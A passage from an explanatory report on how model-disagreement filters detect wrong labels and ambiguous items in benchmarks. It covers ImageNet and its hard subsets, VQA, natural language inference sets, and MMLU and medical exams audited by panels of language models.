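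The predictions were less accurate on other images. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new pictures that researchers collected by ImageNet's original method. Independent human relabelers found wrong labels on 67% of the pictures that all 66 models failed, compared with a predicted 46%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the strictest filters also caught more label errors than predicted, probably because the best classifiers there almost never miss a correctly labelled picture. The precision of a disagreement filter therefore depends on how often models fail valid items, so a maintainer cannot assume that the precision measured on one test set will hold on another.

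### Inside the 1,892 images

Of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 1,892 are misclassified by all 66 supervised models. ReImageNet has a definite annotation for 1,833 of these, and 61% of those have a wrong ImageNet label. If the labels of the 59 unsure cases were all right or all wrong, the figure would be between 60% and 63%. Under ReaL, the figure is 69%.

A further 26% are correctly labelled but show several labelled objects. A model may well have named one of the others, which single-label scoring counts as a mistake. Only 11%, or 204 images, have a correct label and a single kind of object, and no model names anything in the picture. Someone building a hard test set wants these images. In the few remaining images, a model probably gave the duplicate name for the right object.

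An earlier paper, *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021), concluded that label errors had only a minor influence. It tested 11 very different models and called an image "impossible" if at most one of them got it right, which was true of 11.5% of the images. But the label errors it considered came from the confident-learning audit, which had left most of the set unexamined. When Guo required four models to fail, a similar share of images (10.8%) met this criterion, and 41% of them had wrong labels.

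Much of the difficulty remains even when the labels are correct. When Meding and colleagues asked people which of two images would be easier for a neural network, participants chose correctly 81% of the time. After removing known label errors, the researchers found that models did worst on pictures with no clear main object or with an odd presentation. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models. Nearly half were not mistakes, but 40% were obvious errors to a human reviewer.

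A mislabelled image can also be hard. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 2,763 images whose single correct class differs from the original label. Even against the new labels, the models got only 36% to 46% right. EVA-02, the strongest supervised model, scored 35.6% on these images and 96.9% on single-class images whose original label was correct. EVA-02 may have learned the annotators' habits from ImageNet's training labels, which could explain part of that gap. This explains less of the gap for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, which scored 46.1% on the mislabelled images and 80.9% on the correctly labelled ones.

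Some of the new labels may be wrong too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier, partial relabeling by the same group, in which annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from the new label. In about half of the cases, they added that answer to their label or replaced their label with it. Non-experts can also misjudge the images that classifiers get wrong, such as those of rare snakes, and the ReImageNet annotators could see model suggestions while they worked. Both problems could make labels look wrong more often on the images that all models fail, so the 61% may be somewhat too high.

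### What deletion would lose

A strict failure screen and a label-error detector both rely on disagreement between classifiers and the recorded label. To check how similar their selections are, Guo ranked all images by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the label, as a detector might, and took as many of the lowest-ranked images as the strict screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the screen's images. The two selections shared 77% of their images.

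Deleting the 1,892 images would be a poor way to clean ImageNet. It would remove about 1,120 wrong labels and leave about 4,290, so the error rate would fall only from 11.1% to about 9.1%. It would also discard about 715 images with correct labels, including the 204 that are clearly hard.

All 66 models fail every deleted image, so the deletion would not lower any model's score. A model that scored 80% would rise to 83.1%. Deleting only the images with wrong labels would raise it to 81.8%, so the other 1.3 points would come from deleting images whose labels are correct or undecided. The ranking of the 66 models could not change, which might reassure a maintainer who checked it.

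However, deleting these images could put a newer model at a disadvantage and would remove evidence of real progress. On the 41 of these images whose labels both relabelings confirm, the 36 models outside the supervised family score 25% on average, and the best scores 49%.

Meding and colleagues proposed something similar for a different purpose. They suggested removing both the "impossible" images and the "trivial" ones, which nearly all models get right, because neither kind helps to distinguish current models. Without these images, models that had seemed to make the same mistakes differed greatly. That is a good reason to analyse the remaining images separately, but an accuracy score computed on them would no longer describe ImageNet, and the set would need rebuilding whenever models improved.

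### A hard core of verified images

For a larger sample of hard images, Guo took the 5,735 that at least 50 of the 66 supervised models get wrong. Of these, 42% have wrong labels. The 36 models from the other two families, which Guo did not use to select the images, average 22% accuracy on them, compared with 79% on the full validation set.

Both relabelings confirm that 444 of the 5,735 images show their labelled class and no other. The same 36 models average 44% on these images, and the best reaches 70%. Keeping only these verified images doubles the average score but still leaves it 35 points below the models' usual level. The result is almost the same on ImageNet-V2, where the average is 23% before verification and 45% after.

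The comparison shows that wrong labels caused some, but not all, of the models' apparent errors on hard images. The ranking also changed, with one model moving eight places. The 444 images are probably not all of the valid hard ones, because the check rejected every image that had several objects or whose relabelings differed. People are more likely to disagree about difficult images, so those that passed may be the easier part of the valid hard ones.

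### Two published sets of hard images

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard both started from images that a model had misclassified, but their label quality differs greatly. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from new web pictures of 200 ImageNet classes. They removed a picture if either of two ResNet-50 classifiers recognised it in any of ten crops, or gave the right class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, could appear. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then selected clear images that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the classifier filtering, 1,452 were shortlisted, and 80 entered the benchmark.

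No complete relabeling of ImageNet-A exists, so Guo had one volunteer label a random sample of 200 images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could judge 140 of them and found that 14 (10%; 95% confidence interval 5% to 16%) had wrong labels. That rate is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, so the released set shows no measurable build-up of errors. This evidence is weak, because the volunteer missed 29% of the wrong labels on control images with known answers, and the true share of wrong labels could be from 7% to 37% depending on how the 60 unclear images are counted.

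Guo also used ResNet-50 to apply ImageNet-A's automatic rule to ImageNet's own pictures of the same 200 classes, and the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. The comparison is loose because the source pictures differ, but it suggests that the students' selection removed many of the errors the automatic step had collected.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) draws on seven existing image sets. The team kept only the images that CLIP, an image-text model, misclassified in all 324 zoomed and shifted crops, which left 13,925. One team member checked these and flagged 3,133 as doubtful, and groups of students reviewed the flagged images. The team deleted 2,280 of the flagged images and several hundred others, including every image labelled with confusable classes such as "tub" and "bathtub". The final set has 10,980 images, and the team estimated that 14.7% of them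 still had label problems.

The real share seems to be much higher. Guo looked up the images that come from ImageNet in ReImageNet. Of 5,464 such images, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. Among the sketches and photographs from other sources, the same volunteer found wrong labels on 41% of the images that could be decided. Some of these labels may be correct but on objects that are hard to recognise, particularly in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions. ObjectNet's labels record what the photographer placed in the scene.

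For ImageNet-A, the students chose only the few images they were sure of, about one in 18 from the dragonfly shortlist. For ImageNet-Hard, reviewers removed doubtful images and kept the rest, nearly four fifths of the total. A mislabelled image would stay in ImageNet-Hard if nobody noticed the error, but it could enter ImageNet-A only if it looked like a clear picture of its labelled class. This may explain much of the difference in label quality. However, strict selection also favours pictures that people find easy.

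ImageNet-A's images are also hard partly because of how they are framed. Taesiri and colleagues found that enlarging each picture and cropping to its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

### AI judges that miss the errors

Guo also tested two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges of whether a label was right. An image counted as mislabelled only if both models flagged it. On ImageNet images that screens had selected, 86% of these joint flags were correct, and they caught 68% of the wrong labels. These results passed the thresholds Guo had set beforehand.

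On ImageNet-A, the judges flagged only 4% of 600 images and caught just one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found. Correcting the 4% for the judges' known error rates on ImageNet gave an estimate between 0% and 3%, which is also too low by another measure. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two strong models that tend to behave differently agree with each other but not with the label. Such images are far more common in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, and from the excess the researchers calculated that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels, or 5.8%, are wrong.

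The judges also did worse on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images than on the images used to approve them, finding only 40% of the wrong labels. So an AI judge that works on one set of images can fail on another that looks similar, and a test set with few flags may still contain wrong labels. Measuring what a judge misses requires human labels from the same test set.

### Lenient and strict rescoring

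The best model's score on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard rises by 8.0 points under the lenient rescoring described earlier, which still accepts the old labels. It rises by 1.0 point under the strict rescoring, which accepts only what people found in the picture.

An early version of Guo's strict analysis gave a gain of 2.7 points. It compared the original score on all 5,464 images with the strict score on 4,767, which excluded the 697 images in which the annotators had found no ImageNet object. Guo corrected this by using the same images for both scores. About 1.7 of the 2.7 points had come from removing the 697 images.

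The model gave the original label for 50.8% of those 697 images, although ReImageNet lists no such object in them. With 1,000 classes to choose from, that cannot be luck. Either the model has learned which label ImageNet's annotators tend to give such scenes, or the relabeling missed objects that are there. If the relabeling missed objects, strict scoring takes away some deserved credit, and the true gain lies between the two results.

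Corrections changed scores much more than rankings. Under strict scoring, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Gaps between types of model can change more. Volkov and colleagues found that the new ImageNet labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by only 0.05, which narrowed the gap between them from 18.8 points to 13.7. Their scoring accepts a label for any object in the picture, so part of the gain comes from the more generous rule.

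### Disputed answers to questions about pictures

Guo repeated the experiment on VQA v2, a test in which models answer questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo called an answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten gave it. This measures disagreement, and a disputed answer may still be correct. For example, the official answer to "What is this man doing?" is "dissecting worm", which two people gave. Others wrote "examining" or "science".

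In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had disputed answers. The share was typically 44% among questions that a given model failed, and 66% among those that all six tested models failed. The relation fitted on ImageNet predicted these shares to within 1.6 percentage points on average, even though the task was new and the disputed questions were ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

When all six models failed an open-ended question, the official answer was disputed 79% of the time, compared with 1% for yes-or-no questions. If a filter deleted every question that all six models failed, most of the open-ended questions it removed would therefore be ambiguous, but nearly all the yes-or-no questions it removed would be clear.

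The result was different for AdVQA, the dataset introduced in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021). People wrote questions intended to make a leading model answer wrongly. Other people then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the picture was enough to answer the question. Of 33,074 questions that the model had supposedly answered wrongly, 28,522 passed.

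Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2% by a comparable definition. After seeing the result, Guo attributed it to the checkers having removed the ambiguous questions. The two sets also use different photographs, and Sheng and colleagues suggest that people trying to fool a model may ask more specific questions. AdVQA was still very hard for the models of its time. People scored 91% on its test questions and 81% on those of VQA v2, while the best model not used to select the questions scored 34% on AdVQA and 68% on VQA v2.

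## Ambiguous sentence pairs: error or legitimate disagreement

Like disputed answers to photo questions, disputed labels in natural language inference may still be valid. In this task, a person or model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open.

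One ambiguous pair has the premise "The tree-lined avenue extends less than three blocks to the sea" and the hypothesis "The sea isn't even three blocks away". Entailment seems right if the speaker is on the avenue. But the premise does not give the speaker's location, and the speaker could be in another part of town, a mile from the sea, so neutral is defensible too.

Most research on detectors has ignored such cases. In *Annotation Error Detection*, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) reimplemented 18 detectors and tested them on nine English data sets. They counted labels as errors if they were incorrect or if annotators had labeled similar ambiguous items inconsistently. In one set of news articles, for example, "Wimbledon" is labeled "location" in a story but "miscellaneous" in its headline. They left the question of how well detectors find ambiguity to future work.

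### Annotators who judge their own reasons

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a data set to separate errors from human label variation. They sampled 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a widely used inference test, using only pairs on which the original five annotators had split three to two. Four new annotators, all trained in computational linguistics, gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the explanations with names removed and judged whether each made sense for its label.

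A label is valid if at least one annotator who chose it later stood by their explanation, and an error if all of them rejected their own. In the pair about the avenue and the sea, three annotators stood by their explanations for entailment, and one of the three also stood by neutral because the narrator's location is unknown, so both labels are valid. In another pair, the hypothesis is that the Jesuits helped to convert people in Asia. One annotator chose entailment and explained that "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with either sentence. All four annotators later rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it.

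The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item. They later upheld 749 and withdrew 129, or 14.7%. They withdrew 25% of the contradiction labels and 20% of the entailment labels, but only 6% of the neutral ones. The average item still had 1.5 valid labels, down from 1.76 labels originally, so much of the disagreement was not error.

The number of errors depends on who judges. If a label counted as valid only when at least two of the other three annotators accepted its explanation, 236 labels would be errors instead of 129. Some labels now counted as errors would also become valid. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper insert can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. The annotator who chose contradiction withdrew that label, but two colleagues found the explanation sound.

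*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these judgments. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, partly because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. A more telling result is that the odds of annotators rejecting their own explanation were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People who departed from the consensus on these items usually still thought they had a good reason. Some annotators were also much stricter than others, and with only four annotators, one strict judge can noticeably change the error count.

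### What the detectors flagged

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several detectors rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be wrong. Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and records the probability the model gives each label after every pass through the data. A low average marks a suspected error. Metadata Archaeology uses the same probabilities but compares how they change during training with how they change for labels already known to be right or wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead rated how well the annotators' explanations supported their labels.

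The human rankings in the table are based on counts. One uses the votes that 100 crowdworkers cast on each item in an earlier study, another uses the votes of the four annotators, and the last uses the number of times colleagues approved an explanation for the label. Average precision summarises precision over the whole ranking. A random order scores 14.7, the same as the percentage of errors.

| Ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
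|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7 | 18 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Colleagues' approvals | 46.5 | 47 |

GPT-4 was the best automatic detector, but unlike the two training-based methods, it had the advantage of access to the explanations. In every ranking, including the human ones, more than half of the top 100 labels were valid.

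Most of these false flags fell on ambiguous items. In the top 100 of each training-based method, 18 to 30 labels were the only valid label for their item. Subtracting these and the true errors leaves roughly 47 to 64 valid labels on items with more than one valid label. The same subtraction leaves at least 43 for GPT-4.

The way Datamaps works probably explains its part in this. Suppose that on 100 similar sentence pairs, annotators choose entailment 80 times and neutral 20 times, always for good reasons. A model trained on these labels will learn to give neutral a probability of about 0.2. It would learn the same probability if the 20 neutral labels were careless mistakes, because the probability reflects how common a label is on similar items. The training data doesn't include the annotators' reasons, so a valid minority label looks like an error.

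Training signals can still help alongside human votes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by the four annotators' votes and used Datamaps only to break ties, average precision rose to 50.4, the best result in the study.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-4's result is from 2024. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) gave the 500 items to four newer open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached an average precision of 26.8, below GPT-4. The two smallest models did little better than a random order, and sometimes worse. However, this version of the test was harder, because the explanations each model had to judge were written by models rather than by the annotators. Those models had written an explanation for nearly every possible label, so having an explanation was little evidence that a label was valid.

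Zuo and colleagues also deleted the labels that their models flagged, trained two small language models on what was left, and compared their predictions with the votes of 100 crowdworkers on other items. In all 24 combinations of settings, the trained models became better at predicting the most common label. But in 23 of them, the predicted probabilities moved further from the crowd's votes, possibly because deletion often leaves an item with a single label, which is then treated as certain in training.

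In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Hull and colleagues tested seven open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On MNLI pairs with low annotator agreement, the models' answers after reasoning matched the most common human label 61% to 69% of the time. Five of the seven matched it more often before reasoning, but reasoning brought six models' probabilities closer to the distribution of human votes.

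The researchers then gave each model reasoning written by other models. The reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but differences between the models accounted for 83% of the variation in how closely their probabilities matched the votes. Longer reasoning may therefore do little to help a detector that uses probabilities to recognise a valid second label. Neither study tested the leading commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

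### The case for and against a disagreement filter

The main argument for removing ambiguous items comes from Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). If reasonable people read a sentence differently, a model can't be scored fairly against a single label. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. A model can also learn from the training data which answer annotators usually prefer, and then outscore individual people who report their own judgment. The model would appear superhuman without understanding the sentences any better than they do.

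Bowman and Dahl see discarding ambiguous items as the simplest solution. They add that a test can still cover ambiguous language if the question has a clear answer. For instance, one option in a multiple-choice question can be debatable as long as all the others are plainly wrong.

Researchers still use these filters. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests how models assign responsibility and blame. It drops 1,161 of 8,800 questions (13%) because two experts answered them differently and exact matching needs a single answer. Dropping them left the mix of topics similar but changed how often each judgment appeared. This change is a reason to publish a test's composition before and after filtering, as this paper does.

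The opposing argument is that a filtered test no longer represents the task. Bowman and Dahl themselves cite an estimate that 20% of items across several inference data sets are significantly ambiguous. A test without them measures performance on easier language than people use.

A filter also removes items that are hard but not ambiguous, because people make mistakes on hard items too. Suppose a filter requires four of five annotators to agree, and annotators err independently. If each annotator has a 92% chance of labelling an easy item correctly, fewer than four will be right about 5% of the time. For a harder item, where each has a 75% chance, this rises to 37%. The filter would delete valid hard items about seven times as often as valid easy ones.

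*RECON* (2026), a test of the memory of AI agents, reviewed 27 items on which most human annotators disagreed with the answer key. The annotators were wrong on 20, the other seven items were ambiguous, and the key was wrong on none. Deleting all 27 would have removed mostly valid hard items.

The creators instead reported the main score with and without eight items they considered ambiguous, and it rose only from 0.654 to 0.656. But they found those eight in a sample of 200 of the 1,414 items. At that rate, the other 1,214 would contain about 49 more, and removing all the ambiguous items might raise the score by 0.01 to 0.02.

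*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defends a strict filter because keeping an ambiguous question can distort the results, while losing a clear one only reduces coverage. In a check of 400 cases, its automatic filter caught 45 of 56 ambiguous ones but also removed 73 of 344 clear ones. The defence holds if those 73 resemble the clear cases that remain, but if they are harder, removing them also distorts the results.

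Better instructions can prevent some of the disagreement. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) traces part of it to whether readers assume that the two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Annotators who had no instructions on this point had to decide for themselves.

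### One item under three scoring rules

A third approach keeps ambiguous items and scores models against the distribution of human labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal built the ChaosNLI data set for this purpose in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. VariErr's 500 pairs come from ChaosNLI.

In one of these items, a group of men go out for a drink, and the premise describes a beautiful blonde woman at the bar. The hypothesis is that the men did not appreciate her figure. Of 100 people, 56 chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral. Suppose that three models assign the following probabilities:

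| Model | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Majority label | Removal | Distance from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | right | no score | 0.42 |
| Y | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | wrong | no score | 0.07 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | no score | 1.00 |

The last column is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, the distance is

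√(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

For model Y, m is 0.52 for contradiction and 0.48 for neutral. Each of the two sums is about 0.0046, so the distance is √0.0046, or about 0.07.

Under the majority rule, model X gets credit for being nearly certain about a question that divides people, and model Y's near miss scores the same as model Z's absurd answer. Removing the question gives no information about any of the models. Only the distance distinguishes all three, and it ranks model Y first.

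The majority label can also be unstable, even with 100 labels per item. With 56 votes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for contradiction runs from about 46% to 66%, so neutral could be the more common answer in the wider population. When Nie and colleagues asked a second group of 100 people about 200 items from the MNLI part, the second group's majority matched the first group's on only 86% of them. But the two groups' distributions were close, with an average distance of 0.07, so the distribution of answers can be fairly stable even when the majority label is not.

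Nine models from that period were no closer to the human distribution on these pairs than a rule that gives every label the same probability. Models with higher accuracy were not reliably closer to it, so accuracy and closeness to the human distribution measure different abilities. Accuracy was about 90% on the items with the highest agreement and about 50% on those with the lowest. Deleting the low-agreement items would therefore raise accuracy without any change in the models.

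More labels can also expose real errors. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of 100 people later chose neutral. The majority label changed for 32% of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. A disagreement filter with only five votes per item could not have distinguished the headphones item, where the original label was wrong, from the item about the woman at the bar, where people are divided.

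Distributional scoring also has drawbacks. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 5 cents per label, or $5 for an item with 100 labels. At Bowman and Dahl's figures of 45 seconds per label and $15 an hour, the same item would cost about $19. The method also needs either the model's probabilities or many repeated answers from it. The human distribution contains mistakes too. Even after training and screening, Nie and colleagues' annotators averaged only about 92% on items with a clear answer, so a handful of votes for a label may reflect carelessness. VariErr's second round can identify such votes, but it takes even more work.

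Distributional scoring suits tests of whether a model understands how people read a sentence. If an application needs one definite answer, it is reasonable to filter out items people disagree on, as long as someone first checks whether those items are merely hard. Maintainers can also keep the removed items as a separate set and report scores for both sets.

### Text sets built to defeat models

Failure screens make disagreement more common because they keep the items that models get wrong. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a screen called AFLite on four text data sets, including MNLI. AFLite takes one language model's internal representation of every item and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. It removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats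 the process until few easy ones are left. The researchers ran it with 18 models as the "adversary" that supplied the representations.

Screening with stronger adversaries left harder items. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after screening with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33% on those items. Rankings became unstable, partly because all the models now scored within about ten points of each other. Models built on the same base as the adversary usually fell several places.

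Phang and colleagues also found that, on both inference data sets, filtering with stronger adversaries left items on which the original five annotators agreed less. Agreement was consistently high on the items removed in the first round. They could not determine how many of the remaining items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They argue that accuracy against a majority label is a poor measure for such items, and suggest collecting more labels and scoring models against the distribution of those labels.

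A disagreement filter would partly undo the screen. A rule requiring four of five votes would delete about 16% of MNLI's development set, the items with a bare majority of three. Suppose a screen leaves 2,000 items, of which 800 have a bare majority. If a model scores 35% on those and 45% on the others, its overall score is 41%. Applying the filter would raise it to 45% and delete 40% of the test. A change of 4 points could easily reorder models that score within ten points of each other.

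If the 800 deleted items resembled those in ChaosNLI, a larger group of annotators would overturn the labels on about 250 of them. Most people would support the labels on the other 550, although many of those items would be ambiguous. The true number of wrong labels is probably higher than 250, because the screen selects items where models' answers differ from the answer key.

The remaining 1,200 items would be clear to people but hard for the adversary, much like the questions in AdVQA after human checking. They would make a useful test, but one still biased against the adversary and related models, and it would lack the valid items that people also find difficult.

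## MMLU, medical exams and grade-school mathematics: when models dispute the answer key

A wrong answer key is easier to prove for an exam question than for an ambiguous sentence pair, because a specialist can usually look up or work out the answer. But checking a whole exam collection takes many specialists. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. Researchers now use panels of language models to look for errors, because the models can answer all the questions far more cheaply.

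Researchers give each question to several models without showing them the answer key. If enough models choose an answer that differs from the key, the researchers flag the question, then either delete it or send it to a person or another model for review. The loosest rule flags a question when a single model's answer differs from the key, while the strictest also requires every model to give the same answer.

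Confident learning usually relies on a classifier trained on the benchmark's own labels, so the classifier can learn the annotators' mistakes. A panel of language models doesn't need this training, but the models' original training data may include web copies of the exam and its answer key.

### Twelve models against MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 random questions from each subject by hand and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They found errors in more than 9% of these questions and estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. The errors include unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys.

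EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of December 1, 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, one that differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found that 29 of the other 35 were also wrong and left six cases open, so the key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different answer for the other.

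One of the 69 questions is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it takes from net exports.

Even if all six open cases have valid keys, the rule's precision is 91%, far above the 51% average for confident learning on the ten test sets. Deletion would do little harm here, since deleting all 69 questions would raise a model's score from 90% to 91.2%, while correcting the wrong keys instead would raise it to about 91.1%.

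The rule has low recall. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the panel unanimously opposed the original key on only 34 of them (40%). On the other 51, at least one model matched the wrong key or the models disagreed about the right answer. Errors that some models match affect rankings more than the ones the rule caught. The 69 disputed questions lowered all twelve models' scores equally, but a wrong key that only some models match gives those models an undeserved advantage. The 51 missed questions are 0.9% of the set, which could easily reorder models with similar scores.

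The human review also missed errors. If the MMLU-Redux annotators looked at the 29 questions with newly found errors, they missed 46% of the 63 errors the panel caught. If the two searches missed errors independently, the set contains roughly 158 wrong keys (85 × 63 / 34), of which the searches together found 114. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to catch the most obvious errors.

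Some models may match a wrong key because they memorized it. Gema and colleagues found that models gave the recorded answer to some questions with errors, and took this as possible evidence that the models had learned MMLU questions in training. A model can also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. In either case, a panel of models is least likely to find the errors that its own members repeat.

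### What a looser rule adds

Requiring unanimity lowers recall even when every model is good at spotting errors. If each of twelve models rejects a wrong key 93% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve reject it only 42% of the time (0.93¹²). The same requirement protects valid hard questions. If each model has a 60% chance of answering such a question wrong, again independently, all twelve get it wrong only 0.2% of the time.

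The table shows the effect of loosening the rule for an invented set of 5,400 questions. In this set, 150 questions have wrong keys, which each model rejects 93% of the time. Another 300 are valid but hard, and each model misses 60% of them. The remaining 4,950 are valid and easy, and each model misses 3% of them.

| Models that must reject the key | Wrong keys flagged | Valid hard questions flagged | Valid easy questions flagged | Precision | Recall |
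|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 63 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 42% |
| At least 10 | 143 | 25 | 0 | 85% | 95% |
| At least 6 | 150 | 253 | 0 | 37% | 100% |
| At least 1 | 150 | 300 | 1,515 | 8% | 100% |

Allowing two dissenters would work less well in practice than in this example, because real models do not err independently. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure fell to 26% to 27%. Models will therefore unanimously reject the keys of valid hard questions much more often than the table suggests. The looser rules will also more often miss wrong keys that several models have memorised.

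The strictest rule flagged 8.9% of MMStar, and counting weaker levels of agreement raised this to 23.9%. The paper calls even the unanimous cases only candidates for review, because the models' errors are correlated.

A unanimous answer is also less trustworthy on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers from language models to each question in several medical tests. On MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam, all eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers differed from the key. On MedXpertQA, a test at the level of leading experts, all eight agreed on only 29%, but 79.0% of those answers differed from the key. Deleting every question whose unanimous answer differed from the key would remove about 8% of MedQA and 23% of MedXpertQA. Some of the disputed keys may be wrong, but most of those in MedXpertQA are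 probably right. The precision that Yue and Vance measured on MMLU is therefore a poor guide to precision on harder exams.

People who check the flagged questions can safely use a looser rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found and corrected two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions were hard, or depended on an image or another question that the models had not seen. Deleting every reviewed question would have removed valid hard questions along with the two that had wrong keys.

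Detectors that use the models' probabilities instead of their votes can also miss most errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several such signals with the expert labels in MMLU-Redux. The signals found errors more efficiently than random inspection, but each caught only two to four of the nine known faulty questions, and nine questions are too few for a precise estimate.

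Developers also filter training data. The data curation sections of Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and reasoning, cover text and tasks for training. A filter that works well on training data may not suit a test set, which has no outside check on the loss of valid hard items.

### An audit of medical exam keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used a second round of AI review to find out why models had rejected an answer in the key. They gave 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks to twelve models from six developers. All twelve models answered the same 1,448 questions correctly and missed the same 107. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same answer, so they were not just guessing.

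The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from a different developer, audit 612 of the keys. These belonged to the 107 questions that all the models had missed, the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 random questions that all twelve had solved. The researchers shuffled the questions and withheld the models' answers. They showed Claude the key, but it had to choose its own answer before rating the key. Claude flagged 136 keys, and a second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined each one. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key, which it did in 125 cases.

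| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally defensible alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when all twelve models missed a question, the auditors called the key wrong only 17% of the time. They upheld the key for 39% of these questions, and another 43% had a defensible alternative answer or were ambiguous.

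These figures are much lower than the precision of the unanimous rule on MMLU. One reason is that Yue and Vance required all twelve models to give the same answer, while Nananukul and Kejriwal counted any twelve misses, even if the models' answers differed. But agreement explains only part of the gap, because flags were upheld for only 63% of the questions on which at least eight models agreed, compared with six of the other 13 (46%).

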